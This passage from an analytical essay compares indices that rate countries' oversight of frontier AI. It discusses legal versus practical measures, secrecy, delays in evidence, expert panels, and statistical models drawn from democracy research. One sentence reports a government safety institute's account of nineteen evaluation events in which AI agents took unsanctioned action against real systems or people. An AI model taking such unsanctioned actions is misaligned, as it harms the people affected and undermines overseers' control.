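The indicators for AI Governance Effectiveness, one of the four pillars, include public trust in AI, internet use among older people, the number of influential open models and datasets a country has released, and the number of academic papers on AI governance. None of them measures whether a regulator applies the law.

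The methods appendix describes no outside review and gives no margins of error. Chinese national and municipal programs funded the work, which rates China among other countries. Readers can apply the legal rules themselves, so they don't have to trust the team to be fair. They might notice that Zeng and colleagues attribute a fall in the US score to the repeal of an executive order on AI, while the appendix names the United States as an example of a country with the full 100 points for comprehensive legislation. One of these passages may be left over from the previous edition.

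Zeng, Lu and colleagues' *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a narrower index from largely the same team, rates 40 countries on six pillars. Readers can trace only some of its scores to a source. For international participation, the team lists ten declarations, commitments and meetings and ticks those each country took part in. Five of the ten concern governments. Britain has all five ticks and China has two, for the declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and a call to action on military AI. The team then converts the counts to a common scale by comparing countries. Readers can check every tick, but a government can sign all of these texts without examining any AI models.

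The *Global Index for AI Safety* gives a "public information survey" as its source for laws and publishes no rule for awarding points for them. It lists the laws it counted, and the team acknowledges that many are about cybersecurity. Britain's entry is the Online Safety Act and Japan's is a cybersecurity bill.

Government strategies against existential risks from AI make up 60 percent of the pillar on existential safety, but the team found no such strategy anywhere. The remaining 40 percent comes from grades that a panel of experts gave to AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Only the United States, Britain and China had graded companies, so no other country could score above zero. The United States gets credit for safety planning by Anthropic, which had the best grade of the six companies, a D+, whether or not the US government oversees Anthropic.

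### Recording duties without adding them up

Schwab and colleagues recorded each relevant duty separately and gave no points for governance. Five researchers read the official texts of twenty jurisdictions, with language models helping to extract passages. In the evaluation category, for example, a provision counted only if it directed an identified actor to measure or check something and specified what. A duty to hold an annual audit did not count if the text did not say what the auditor must examine. For each provision that counted, the researchers recorded details such as the kind of check, what it examines, and the stage of a model's life at which it happens.

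In most policy trackers, a blank can mean that a country has no rule or that nobody looked. Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" of a duty only after a researcher had searched every class of official source and an outside expert had seen the findings and identified nothing further. If the search was incomplete, they marked the area as "coverage uncertain". South Africa received confirmed absences in all four areas because its government had withdrawn the only candidate, a draft national policy, in April 2026.

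This would be a good basis for an index, but it isn't an index yet. Schwab and colleagues warn that a count of provisions shows how densely a jurisdiction regulates but is a poor measure of how strong its obligations are. They also built their categories partly from the EU AI Act and acknowledge that this partly explains the EU's complete coverage. Fixing a scoring rule in advance prevents scorers from favoring a jurisdiction later, but the rule can already resemble one jurisdiction's approach.

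The projects differ in how they treat EU law when they assess France. The *Global Index for AI Safety* lists no French law on AI safety, although the EU AI Act had entered into force six months earlier. The rule for the AGILE Index, published five months later, counts regional laws as national ones. Schwab and colleagues give France two rows, one for its own instruments and one for EU law. Each choice is defensible, and the example item would need a similar one, because a French regulator may do nothing before a release while the AI Office acts for the whole EU.

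| | Who gathers the evidence | Who checks it | How it becomes a score | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adeleke and colleagues | Researchers for each country | Coordinators, global reviewers and a central team | Points by type of document and number of initiatives, then fixed weights | Rank intervals from alternative calculations |
| Zeng and colleagues | The index team, partly from other databases | No outside check described | Points for legal status, rescaled data, then averages | None |
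| *Global Index for AI Safety* | The index team, partly from other databases | No outside check described | Ticks, rescaled data and borrowed grades | None |
| Schwab and colleagues | Five researchers | Outside experts for all twenty jurisdictions | No governance score | Labels for uncertain coverage and low-confidence translations |

### When rules stay on paper

A government can publish a rule and never apply it. The Global Center on AI Governance, the South African think tank behind the responsible AI index, reported in a press release carried by Zawya that it found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of cases where a framework was active. In the Global South, the figure was 45 percent. On children's rights, for example, 55 countries had a framework, but only 27 of them showed evidence of implementation.

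Governments do not necessarily ignore the other 45 percent, since some of those rules may be too new to have produced anything, and officials may apply others without publishing what they do. Adeleke and colleagues say that differences in transparency and access to information affect how much evidence their researchers can find. This could explain part of the lower figure for the Global South.

The 55 percent could also be too high, because the index treats a government program on the topic as evidence of implementation even if the program achieves nothing. Adeleke and colleagues say that they don't directly assess whether measures are effective. For frontier AI oversight, the share of legal powers that an agency has actually used would be more useful, but the index doesn't include it.

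Economists faced a similar problem in measuring the independence of central banks. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the legal charters of central banks in 72 countries on features such as the governor's term and who can dismiss the governor, and also measured how often governors actually changed. In Argentina, the law gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom governors offered to resign when a new government, or even a new finance minister, took office. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor were associated with higher inflation.

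The central bank results don't show how large the gap between law and practice is for frontier AI, but they suggest that it differs between countries. That distorts comparisons more than a large gap that is the same everywhere. Legal scores would still put countries in roughly the right order if every government applied half of its rules, but the order can be badly wrong if some apply nearly all of their rules and others almost none, as it would have been for Britain and the EU on the example item.

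### The records that oversight leaves

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti calculated turnover from public records of when central bank governors took and left office. A defender of document-based scoring can therefore reply that practice also leaves records, and that a scorer can apply fixed rules to them as easily as to statutes.

Frontier AI oversight leaves some records. The date of the European Commission's first formal requests to developers is public, and so are a commissioner's remarks about the answers. According to Schwab and colleagues, AISI published an account in July 2026 of nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A scorer could use that account as evidence that AISI tests models, but it would not show how many it tests before release. Parliamentary answers, budgets and staff numbers can help too. A regulator's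 recall of a widely used model would also be visible, because the model's customers would notice within hours.

Much of the most informative material stays confidential. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect the confidentiality of information it obtains while applying the act, which would cover much of what companies tell it and what its evaluators find. California's law exempts companies' reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, though from 2027 the state will publish an anonymized, aggregated summary of them each year. If AISI finds a serious problem and the developer quietly postpones the release to fix it, the public may never hear about it, even though this is one of the most important things oversight can achieve.

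National security adds to the difficulty. Schwab and colleagues left defense and security instruments out of their mapping because governments often don't publish them, so a researcher cannot tell whether a missing instrument is unpublished or doesn't exist. This limit is reasonable for a study of civilian rules, but it could exclude much of frontier AI oversight, since security agencies have an obvious interest in whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

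Missing records also predictably bias comparisons against countries that publish less. Suppose two countries' agencies each test six models before release, and one publishes all six results while the other publishes none. Both countries should get the same score on the example item, but a document scorer would probably give the second a 0. Checking the scorer's work would not help, because the score follows correctly from the public record. V-Dem faces the same problem when measuring political killings.

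Some public records are hard to interpret. A regulator that has never fined a developer may be timid, or developers may be complying because they expect it to fine violations. An index that gave points for fines would reward a country whose developers keep breaking the rules.

A scorer could partly handle this by applying Schwab and colleagues' distinction to practice as well as law. The example item would score 0 only where a reasonably open government had no record of any check. Where secrecy could hide a check, the scorer would write "coverage uncertain" and leave the item unscored. This would be honest, but the missing scores would probably be concentrated where governments test models in secret.

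### How old the evidence is

Collecting and checking documents takes time, and the four projects differ widely in how much.

| | Evidence ends | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adeleke and colleagues | 30 September 2025 | 2026, July at the earliest | At least nine months |
| Zeng and colleagues | March 2025 for desk research | July 2025 | About four months |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | Between October 2024 and February 2025, depending on the source | 7 February 2025 | Up to about three months |
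| Schwab and colleagues | 30 July 2026 | August 2026 | About a month at most |

(The earliest possible date for the responsible AI index comes from its own footnotes, which cite a document that the authors opened on 1 July 2026.)

An index's stated end date can make it seem more current than it is, because some of its data are much older. For instance, the AGILE Index measures companies' willingness to adopt AI with a survey from 2022.

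More checking seems to delay publication. The responsible AI index has the most layers of review and the longest wait before publication. Schwab and colleagues had outside experts look at every jurisdiction and still published within weeks, but they covered twenty jurisdictions and only four areas of governance.

AI oversight can change a lot in nine months. When evidence for the responsible AI index closed, California's law on frontier models was not yet in force, and the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models for another ten months. Someone who consulted the index in late 2026 would have learned nothing about either development, or about how governments responded to the intrusions in July.

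Even a short delay can matter when a rating measures practice. Schwab and colleagues stopped collecting evidence three days before the Commission's enforcement powers began and 25 days before it sent its first formal requests. The timing barely affects their data, because they coded the text of an existing law, but a scorer looking for uses of those powers on the same day would have found none.

One remedy is to update continuously, as Schwab and colleagues do with their database, depositing dated versions of it. Entries can then change as new evidence appears, without waiting for the next edition. Changes to the scoring rules are harder to handle. Adeleke and colleagues revised their method so much between the first and second editions that they don't compare total scores across the two, only simpler facts that both recorded, such as whether a framework existed and whether it was binding.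 Similarly, whenever regulators acquired a new kind of power, the makers of a frontier AI index would have to either keep the old rules and miss the change, or rewrite them and rescore the earlier years from archived documents.

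## How documents and expert judgment can be combined

Document scorers and experts tend to make mistakes for different reasons. A document scorer misses whatever an agency keeps secret and can mistake a strong law for strong practice. An expert may know about a secret test but overrate its importance, or apply a stricter standard than experts on other countries do. A third position is therefore that a rating should use both sources, so that each can be used to correct some of the other's mistakes.

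Researchers who measure democracy already combine different kinds of data. *Different Types of Data and the Validity of Democracy Measures* (Skaaning 2018) compares 13 datasets, six of which use more than one kind, and argues that no kind is best in every respect. Observable facts can mislead even when accurate. For example, a count of killed journalists would make North Korea look tolerant, because reporters there avoid criticizing the government for fear of punishment.

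Combining documents with expert judgment helps only if the two sources make different errors. If an expert learned about a regulator from the same press release the document scorer read, the expert's rating adds little information, even though it looks like more evidence. This problem affects some ways of combining the sources more than others.

### Experts grade from a shared file

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than states, but it shows how a panel can work from a shared file of evidence. For the summer edition, the institute's staff chose nine companies based on a public model leaderboard, continued investment in frontier systems, and regional balance. The index covers 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Thirty-five came from the previous edition, so readers can follow changes over time, and the two new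 ones cover safety incidents and military use.

The staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from model documentation, research papers, benchmark results and journalism. They also sent a 35-question survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. They compiled all of this into grading sheets that define each indicator, explain why it matters, list related provisions in EU and US state rules, and set out the evidence for each company. On tests for biological and chemical risk, for example, Anthropic's entry lists the kinds of tests, the model versions tested and the company's reasoning, while DeepSeek's is marked "Not Mentioned".

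Seven reviewers, most of them academics, received the sheets and gave each company one letter grade per domain. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count, and some did not grade every domain. The sheets described absolute standards, so all nine companies could fail. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

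Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below 2.3, the usual value of a C+, and appears as a C in the report's table but a C+ in its text. Readers can't tell whether the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI reflects broad agreement or one generous reviewer, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

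The institute does publish some disagreement by quoting reviewers anonymously. Reviewers interpreted gaps in the same sheet differently. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

The institute acknowledges several limits of this method. Companies control what they disclose, so poor practice is hard to distinguish from poor transparency. The staff can't verify companies' claims and have to assume that official reports are true. Reviewers' backgrounds also shape their judgments, and letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

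### What a model would add, and what changes for states

Using a measurement model to adjust for strict reviewers would help this panel less than it helps V-Dem. If everyone who grades a domain grades all nine companies, a strict reviewer lowers every company's average by about the same amount, and the ranking within that domain hardly changes.

Reviewers' strictness matters more when comparing domains. The institute calls existential safety the weakest domain, and no company scored above a D+ in it. The companies may well be weakest there, but a harsher set of reviewers would produce the same pattern. A model could separate the two explanations by using reviewers who graded several domains. It could do the same for changes between editions, such as OpenAI's drop from C+ to C after the panel gained a member.

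The model would also estimate each reviewer's reliability and give credible intervals, but it would need coarser grades. A scale of 13 letter grades has 12 thresholds to estimate, and a reviewer who grades nine companies in six domains supplies at most 54 grades to estimate them from. Dropping pluses and minuses would leave five grades and four thresholds.

Several things would change if the panel graded states:

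- **Knowledge.** One person can follow nine companies, but few people know how officials behave in more than one or two countries. A shared file would let every expert rate every regime. A British expert's rating of Japan might be no better than the file, but it would show how strict that expert is, much as a vignette does.
- **Context.** The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they can judge Chinese companies fairly. It says that Z.ai's grade largely reflects this regulation rather than the company's own leadership on safety. In a rating of states, the same regulation would be part of what the experts grade.
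- **Conflicts of interest.** David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, was a founding research director at AISI. That is useful experience for grading Anthropic, but it would be a conflict of interest for grading Britain. Many of the people who know what a testing agency really does have worked for it.
- **Surveys.** A regulator could fill in a questionnaire, but confidentiality rules would prevent it from answering some of the most useful questions.

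For the example item, the British file would note that no statute provides for a check, quote the minister's remark about engaging with developers, and include AISI's published account of its evaluation runs. An expert would then decide whether this evidence amounts to a 1, and could add anything they know about how thorough the tests were.

### Predicting expert scores from observable facts

Another design fits a model to experts' scores from an earlier period, then uses it to estimate later scores without them. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) applies this to democracy, where some scholars suspect that experts have become more pessimistic and now give countries lower scores as a result. The paper estimates the scores experts would have given if they had kept scoring as they did before.

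Researchers collected 26 facts about each country that require little judgment, including the share of the population with the right to vote, the vote and seat shares of the largest parties, and whether an election had changed who governs. They then trained a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, to predict existing democracy scores from these facts. One tree might divide countries by whether several parties compete in elections, divide each group again by the largest party's share of seats, and predict the average score of the group in which a country lands. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data, and the forest averages their predictions.

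The training data stopped before 2000, well before talk of democratic decline became common. From 2000 onward, the forest predicted scores from the facts alone. The team repeated this for three indices and compared the average predicted and published scores of 167 countries on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Index | Last year compared | Published average | Predicted average | Decline starts (published) | Decline starts (predicted) |
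|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's Polyarchy | 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 | 2013 | 2018 |
| Polity2 | 2018 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 2016 | 2017 |
| Freedom House | 2022 | 0.526 | 0.641 | 2006 | 2018 |

The predictions match Polity2 almost exactly and stay within 0.05 of Polyarchy, but they diverge sharply from Freedom House after 2005. Around its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded several questions and increased its number of analysts from 14 to 23. Weitzel and colleagues think such changes may explain the gap. They can't say whether the old or the new scores are better, because their method tests whether an index is consistent over time, not whether it is right.

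The results held up when the team ended the training data in 2005 or 2010, and when it left out the most influential facts one at a time. A forest might also fail to predict a decline only because it was trained on decades of progress. To check this, the team trained forests on earlier periods of rising democracy, and those forests predicted the declines of the interwar years and the 1970s well.

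The 26 facts do not directly measure what is hardest to observe, such as the freedom of the press, but Weitzel and colleagues argue that these facts can still reflect it. A government that silences the press should do better at the next election, and the change would then show in the facts. The method needs only a correlation between what anyone can see and what only experts can judge. Weitzel and colleagues concede that this correlation may not always be enough. For Hungary, India and Turkey, among others, the predictions are more favorable than the Polyarchy scores, so either the experts are too pessimistic or the facts leave something out.

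For frontier AI oversight, the facts might include whether a statute gives an agency access to models, how many staff test them, how many evaluations the agency has published and how many formal requests it has sent. One reason to use such facts is that expert coding is slow and expensive, as Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues' companion paper, *Measuring electoral democracy with observables* (2025), notes. An index could survey experts every few years and use predictions based on these facts in between.

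There isn't enough data for this yet. For two of the indices, the forest learned from scores going back to 1900, while rules on frontier AI are few and recent. The correlation between visible and hidden facts may also be weaker for AI oversight. Press censorship eventually affects elections, but if AISI persuades a developer to fix a dangerous model before release, public numbers may not change. A forest trained mostly on open governments would share the document scorer's bias against agencies that publish little.

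The forest also learns any bias the experts had during the training years. If they gave the EU too much credit for its statutes, the predicted ratings would be too high as well. The forest would most realistically be used later, to check whether a long-running panel has changed its standards.

### Documents and ratings in one model

Documents can also enter a measurement model alongside expert judgments, as separate indicators of the same latent variable. *A Global Measure of Judicial Independence, 1948–2012* (Linzer and Staton, 2015) does this by combining eight existing measures of how independent courts are in practice, covering 200 countries. They include an expert survey, several scales coded by research teams, and the share of a country's money that people keep in banks. The reasoning for including the last measure is that people trust banks more when they expect courts to protect their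 property.

Let $x_{kt}$ be the true independence of courts in country $k$ and year $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the categories of measure $r$ are numbered from 1, the probability that it puts the country in category $m$ is

$$\Pr(y_{rkt}=m)=\text{logit}^{-1}\big(\beta_r(\tau_{r,m}-x_{kt})\big)-\text{logit}^{-1}\big(\beta_r(\tau_{r,m-1}-x_{kt})\big)$$

where $\text{logit}^{-1}(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$, each $\tau$ is a threshold and $\beta_r$ is the measure's reliability. This is almost V-Dem's formula for an expert's answer, with a whole dataset in place of the rater and a slightly different curve. The prior connects each year to the one before:

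$$x_{kt}\sim N(x_{k,t-1},\ \sigma_k^2), \quad \text{restricted to values between 0 and 1}$$

V-Dem rejected this kind of smoothing because it blurs abrupt changes. Linzer and Staton reduce the problem by estimating a separate $\sigma_k$ for each country, so that scores in volatile countries can jump. They also suggest splitting a country's series where a break is known. The EU's series would need such a split at the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

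The model handles missing data well. Although 58 percent of the possible values from the eight measures were missing, it used whatever was available for each country and year. The scores also didn't depend much on the weakest proxy, the bank statistic. When Linzer and Staton removed it, the new scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the old ones. But stable scores can still be wrong, and the 2022 conference abstract *Measures of De Facto Judicial Independence* pointed out that nobody had yet studied the validity of these scores or of V-Dem's on the same subject.

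A version for the example item can keep V-Dem's formula for the experts' answers. Documents would supply yes-or-no signs, such as whether a statute lets a public body demand a model before release. A sign with two possible values has only one threshold, so for regime $j$ and sign $i$ the formula becomes

$$\Pr(d_{ji}=1)=\Phi(\beta_i z_j-\gamma_i)$$

where $z_j$ is how far a public body really checks models before release. The model then multiplies the prior by the probability of every expert answer and every documentary sign:

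$$p(z_j\mid y,d)\ \propto\ p(z_j)\prod_r \Pr(y_{jr}\mid z_j)\prod_i \Pr(d_{ji}\mid z_j)$$

In an invented regime that resembles Britain's, no statute gives a public body power over unreleased models, a public record shows that an agency tested one, and an expert answers 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the example limits $z$ to −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which stand for the item's four answers and are equally likely at the start. The expert has a reliability of 1 and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. A statute is a weak sign of practice, with $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0$, and a record of a test is a strong one, with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=-2$.

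| True level | Probability of no statute | Probability of a test record | Probability that the expert answers 1 | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: not at all | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 1: only when the developer agrees | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 2: required for some models | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 3: required for all, with power to delay release | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

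The probability of level 1 would be 0.40 based on the documents alone and 0.41 based on the expert alone. Combining them raises it to 0.58. The missing statute lowers the regime's rating only slightly, whereas adding up legal provisions would have put the regime at the bottom.

The example assumes that the statute has a low $\beta$. A real model would have to estimate $\beta$ from how well statutes match the other signs, and the estimate could be high. If the data contained twenty legal provisions and only two experts per country, the provisions would mostly agree with one another, and the model might treat the experts as unreliable. The latent variable would then measure the strength of the law on paper. A designer could prevent this by using only a few legal signs or by giving the law its own latent variable.

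### When the experts have read the file

Multiplying the probabilities in the table is correct only if the expert's error is unrelated to the errors in the documents. Suppose the expert answered 1 only because they had read in the file that there was no statute and that an agency had tested a model. The answer then adds no evidence, so the probability of level 1 should stay at 0.40, but multiplying would still raise it to 0.58.

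Critics of shared files can make the same objection to a panel whose grades are simply averaged. If the errors of $n$ raters each have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two raters' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If five raters make independent errors, each with a variance of 1, the error variance of their average score is 0.20. Now suppose that a file of documents corrects many individual mistakes and lowers each rater's variance to 0.6, but gives their errors a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average rises to 0.36, so the panel is less accurate even though each expert is more accurate.

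The comparison changes if the experts were never independent. People who study the same regulator often read the same news and attend the same conferences. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3 without the file, the starting figure would be 0.44, and the file would improve the panel. Whether the file helps therefore depends mainly on how strongly experts' errors are correlated before they see it, and nobody has measured this for frontier AI oversight.

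In either case, V-Dem's model assumes independent errors, so the raters' closer agreement would make its credible intervals too narrow.

Research on human rights offers some indirect evidence of the danger. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) examined two widely used scales of political repression. Different teams produce the scales, but both code the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. Both scales suggest that repression hardly changed over 35 years. Fariss argues that the reports became stricter as monitors looked harder and in more places for abuse, and counted more acts as abuse. Amnesty, for instance, did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, because they were not among its initial concerns.

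Fariss built a model in which the thresholds of the report-based scales could move from year to year. Its fixed baseline was a set of records of extreme events such as genocides, which researchers update as new information appears. The estimates then showed that respect for human rights had improved. If this is right, the two scales agreed partly because their makers relied on the same reports. The conclusion depends on the baseline being steady, though. The coders were also scoring the reports, whereas experts given a file can draw on what they know from elsewhere as well.

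Defenders of a shared file can point out that experts don't simply repeat it, as the AI Safety Index reviewers' different readings of the same gaps suggest. They can also change the procedure. Experts could first rate each country they know without the file, then read it and rate again, and the index would keep both answers. The first answers preserve what the experts knew independently, and the difference between the two shows how far the file moved them. A model could then give all the second answers on regime $j$ a common error, $u_j$:

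$$\tilde{y}_{jr}=z_j+u_j+e_{jr}$$

Here $u_j$ is the error in the file's account of that regime. The model could compare the two rounds to estimate the typical size of these errors and widen its intervals to match. The joint model could use the first answers alongside the documentary signs with much less double counting.

The file is most likely to mislead experts when a government publishes little, because a nearly empty file could lead all of them to answer 0. The AI Safety Index gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment after finding no mention of biological or cyber tests for its model. That grade may be fair to a company that was free to publish its tests, but security agencies often aren't free to publish theirs.

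## Whether the model can correct errors that experts share

Experts can make the same mistake even if they haven't read the same file. They may follow the same news, know the same officials, or have become pessimistic about the same events. V-Dem did not build its model to remove these shared errors. After adjusting for scale differences and reliability, the model treats the remaining errors, which Pemstein and colleagues call "non-systematic mistakes", as unrelated to one another.

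Better statistics alone would not correct an error that all of a country's experts share. Suppose a country's true value is 0.5 and all its experts overrate it by 0.5. They will give the same answers as unbiased experts would give for a country whose true value is 1.0, so the answers cannot show which case is true. Asking experts to rate a regime before and after they read a shared file can reveal the file's influence. This method does not work for a belief that experts picked up over many years, because there are no ratings from before they held it.

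### What a shared error does to a score

Suppose each rater's random error has a standard deviation of 1, and all the raters also overrate the country by 0.5. Averaging the answers of $n$ raters reduces the random part but leaves the shared part as it was. The typical error of the average (the square root of its mean squared error) is

$$\sqrt{0.5^2+\frac{1}{n}}$$

A model that is blind to the bias reports only $1/\sqrt{n}$.

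| Raters | Real typical error | Error the model reports | How often the 95 percent interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 80% |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 6% |

Going from five raters to fifty cuts the reported error by more than two-thirds but the real error by less than a quarter, and even a million raters could not bring the real error below 0.5. Although the panel of fifty is slightly more accurate than the panel of five, its credible interval almost always misses the true value.

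A shared error of this size would be hard to notice. If it varied from country to country with a standard deviation of 0.5, the errors of two experts on the same country would have a correlation of only 0.2 (0.25 ÷ 1.25). The experts would still disagree a lot, so someone looking at their answers might conclude that their errors were independent.

The harm from a shared bias depends on which experts share it. If experts overrate every country by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, because the model places countries relative to one another. If only the experts on Britain overrate their country, Britain moves up the ranking. If experts everywhere become harsher in the same year, oversight will seem to have weakened around the world.

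### Strict standards and false beliefs

Vignettes and bridge coders can reveal a standard that all the experts on one country share, such as leniency. A shared false belief about the country is harder to detect. Suppose experts on Britain all think that AISI tests models thoroughly before release, when in fact it often just meets the developers. They would overrate Britain, but they would rate the vignettes as other people do, because the vignettes don't mention AISI. Their ratings of a second country wouldn't reveal the mistake either.

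The model also gives each expert one set of thresholds for all years. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, concede in their defense of it, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, that the model probably couldn't adjust if all of a country's experts became stricter together for some of the years they rate. V-Dem's experts on 1789–1920 tend to be somewhat less strict than its experts on the present, probably because they have different comparisons in mind, and V-Dem adjusts its priors to compensate. Since 2020 it has also asked new experts on recent years to rate selected dates back to 1900, so that they compare the present with a longer history.

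Frontier AI oversight has no long history for experts to rate, so an index could instead include the same vignettes in its survey every year. If experts rated the same vignette lower in 2027 than in 2026, they would probably have become stricter, and the model could adjust their thresholds by that amount.

### The dispute over democratic decline

Political scientists have argued for several years over whether experts' standards have shifted in this way. V-Dem and Freedom House, which both rely on expert judgment, report that democracy has declined worldwide. Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, suspect that part of the reported decline comes from a shift in the experts' standards. They built an index from twelve indicators that require little judgment, such as whether the ruling party lost the last election, what share of seats it holds, and whether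 the constitution limits the leader's time in office. The index has been almost flat in recent years.

Their explanation starts from the news. Media coverage of democratic decline has grown, and experts who read it may have become harsher about the countries they rate. If this adds the same error $b_t$ to every country's score in year $t$, then

$$\text{change in average score} = \text{change in democracy} + \text{change in } b_t$$

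and the scores alone can't show how much of a decline belongs to each part.

The best argument for this view is that ruling parties are not losing less often. Leaders usually attack courts and the press to stay in power, so ruling parties should lose less often if such attacks have become more common or more successful. Little and Meng find that the rate at which they lose has hardly changed since the early 2000s. They accept that there could be other reasons for this, such as voters punishing leaders who make such attacks. They also think that biased experts and incomplete facts could each explain part of the gap, which is small to begin with because the expert-based scores show only a modest decline.

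Knutsen and colleagues reply that elected leaders now tend to undermine democracy in ways that these facts miss. A leader who pressures broadcasters and judges doesn't need to stuff ballot boxes. They also show that the index gives strange results for individual countries. China gets a perfect score for 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, partly because its constitution then had term limits. Turkey gets its highest score for 1980, the year of a military coup.

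Little and Meng answer that they built the index to summarize world trends and had warned against using it for single countries. This is a fair response to the examples, since errors in single countries can cancel out in a world average. But it doesn't address another of their critics' findings, that data are more often missing for countries where V-Dem records a decline, and this pattern biases the world average too.

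Knutsen and colleagues then looked for signs of growing pessimism in V-Dem's own data. If all experts had become gloomier, most countries' scores should have fallen, but only 32 countries clearly declined between 2012 and 2022. Eleven improved, and more than a hundred showed no clear change. Gloomier experts might also lower their ratings of earlier years, which they can revise when they submit new ones. But fewer than 1.4 percent of experts changed any of the ratings examined, and their changes did not lean toward pessimism. Countries' scores also did not move together more from year to year than in the past.

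These tests would detect a large, sudden shift more easily than a small, gradual one. V-Dem treats a change as clear only when its 95 percent credible interval excludes zero. If every country's score fell slightly because experts had become more pessimistic, most countries would still show no clear change, but clear declines would outnumber clear improvements. The actual counts fit that pattern as well as they fit real declines in a few dozen countries. Experts whose standards have risen may also not revisit their old answers.

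The pattern of falling scores is stronger evidence in V-Dem's favor. In countries that declined, scores fell most often for censorship, free expression and the repression of civil society, and least often for matters such as vote buying. General pessimism among the experts should have lowered both groups of scores.

Freedom House's scores for elections have stayed roughly level since 2006, while its scores for civil liberties have fallen. Its experts therefore agree with Little and Meng about elections and disagree mostly about what else to count. Freedom House also requires evidence of a real event and its effects before it changes a score. This makes it harder for analysts' mood alone to change a score, but they still decide which events to put forward, and they may notice more of them when the news often reports democratic decline.

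### Are the gloomiest people doing the rating?

Experts could also share a bias if gloomy people are more likely to volunteer for surveys. The group Bright Line Watch regularly surveys political scientists at US universities about democracy. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, most of whom belong to the group, found in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024) that people who answered many of its surveys rated US democracy no lower than people who answered only one or two.

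They also looked at exposure to online debate. In October 2022, political scientists who didn't use Twitter gave US democracy an average of 65 out of 100. Those who used it without regularly posting about US democracy gave 68, and those who posted about it at least weekly gave 66. If exposure to bad news lowered experts' ratings, those who didn't use Twitter should have given the highest average, but they gave the lowest.

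In a 2023 survey, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues compared country ratings from 60 political scientists whom V-Dem had invited to be raters and 484 whom it hadn't. The invited group gave higher average ratings to 12 of 13 countries, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. People willing to work for V-Dem gave higher ratings to all 13 countries than those unwilling to.

Forecasts are a firmer test than ratings because they can eventually be checked against events. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* reports that experts who had completed only one or two surveys were the most pessimistic and the least accurate, while those who had completed ten or more were less pessimistic and more accurate.

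This is good evidence that V-Dem doesn't attract unusually gloomy political scientists. But all these comparisons are between experts, so they can't reveal a bias that the whole profession shares, as Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge. Little and Meng welcome the checks but note that none directly tests the bias they propose, which changes over time and affects everyone.

Comparing experts with other people provides a little more evidence. Bright Line Watch's experts consistently rate US democracy about ten points higher than the American public does, so they are hardly alarmist by that standard. But across 30 democratic principles, their assessments correlate at about 0.8 with those of Democrats and much less with those of Republicans. The experts and Democrats may both be right, but a critic could reasonably ask whether a panel with different politics would have given the same scores.

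Trusting whichever measure needs less judgment would not settle the matter either, because accurate facts can mislead. For example, an accurate count of killed journalists gives a misleading picture of press freedom in North Korea. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, Crasnow (2025) distinguishes between whether the raters are detached, whether the procedure is reliable, and whether the result is accurate.

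### An experiment with restaurants

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested more directly whether pessimism about the world affects how experts see their own countries. In a short voluntary survey added to V-Dem's 2024 update, they asked experts how democracy had changed over the past decade, both worldwide and in the country they knew best, and how the quality of restaurants in that country had changed. The team converted the answers, which ran from "substantially declined" to "substantially increased", to a scale from 0 to 1.

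Of the 334 experts who took part, 88 percent thought democracy had declined worldwide. Experts who were gloomier about the world also tended to be gloomier about their own country. This may be because global pessimism distorts their local judgments, or because experts who watch their own country decline assume the rest of the world is doing the same.

The team randomized the order of the questions to separate these explanations. About half the experts answered the question about the world first, so that they would have global decline in mind when they judged their own country.

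| Average rating of | Own country first | World first | Difference (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in own country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants in own country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

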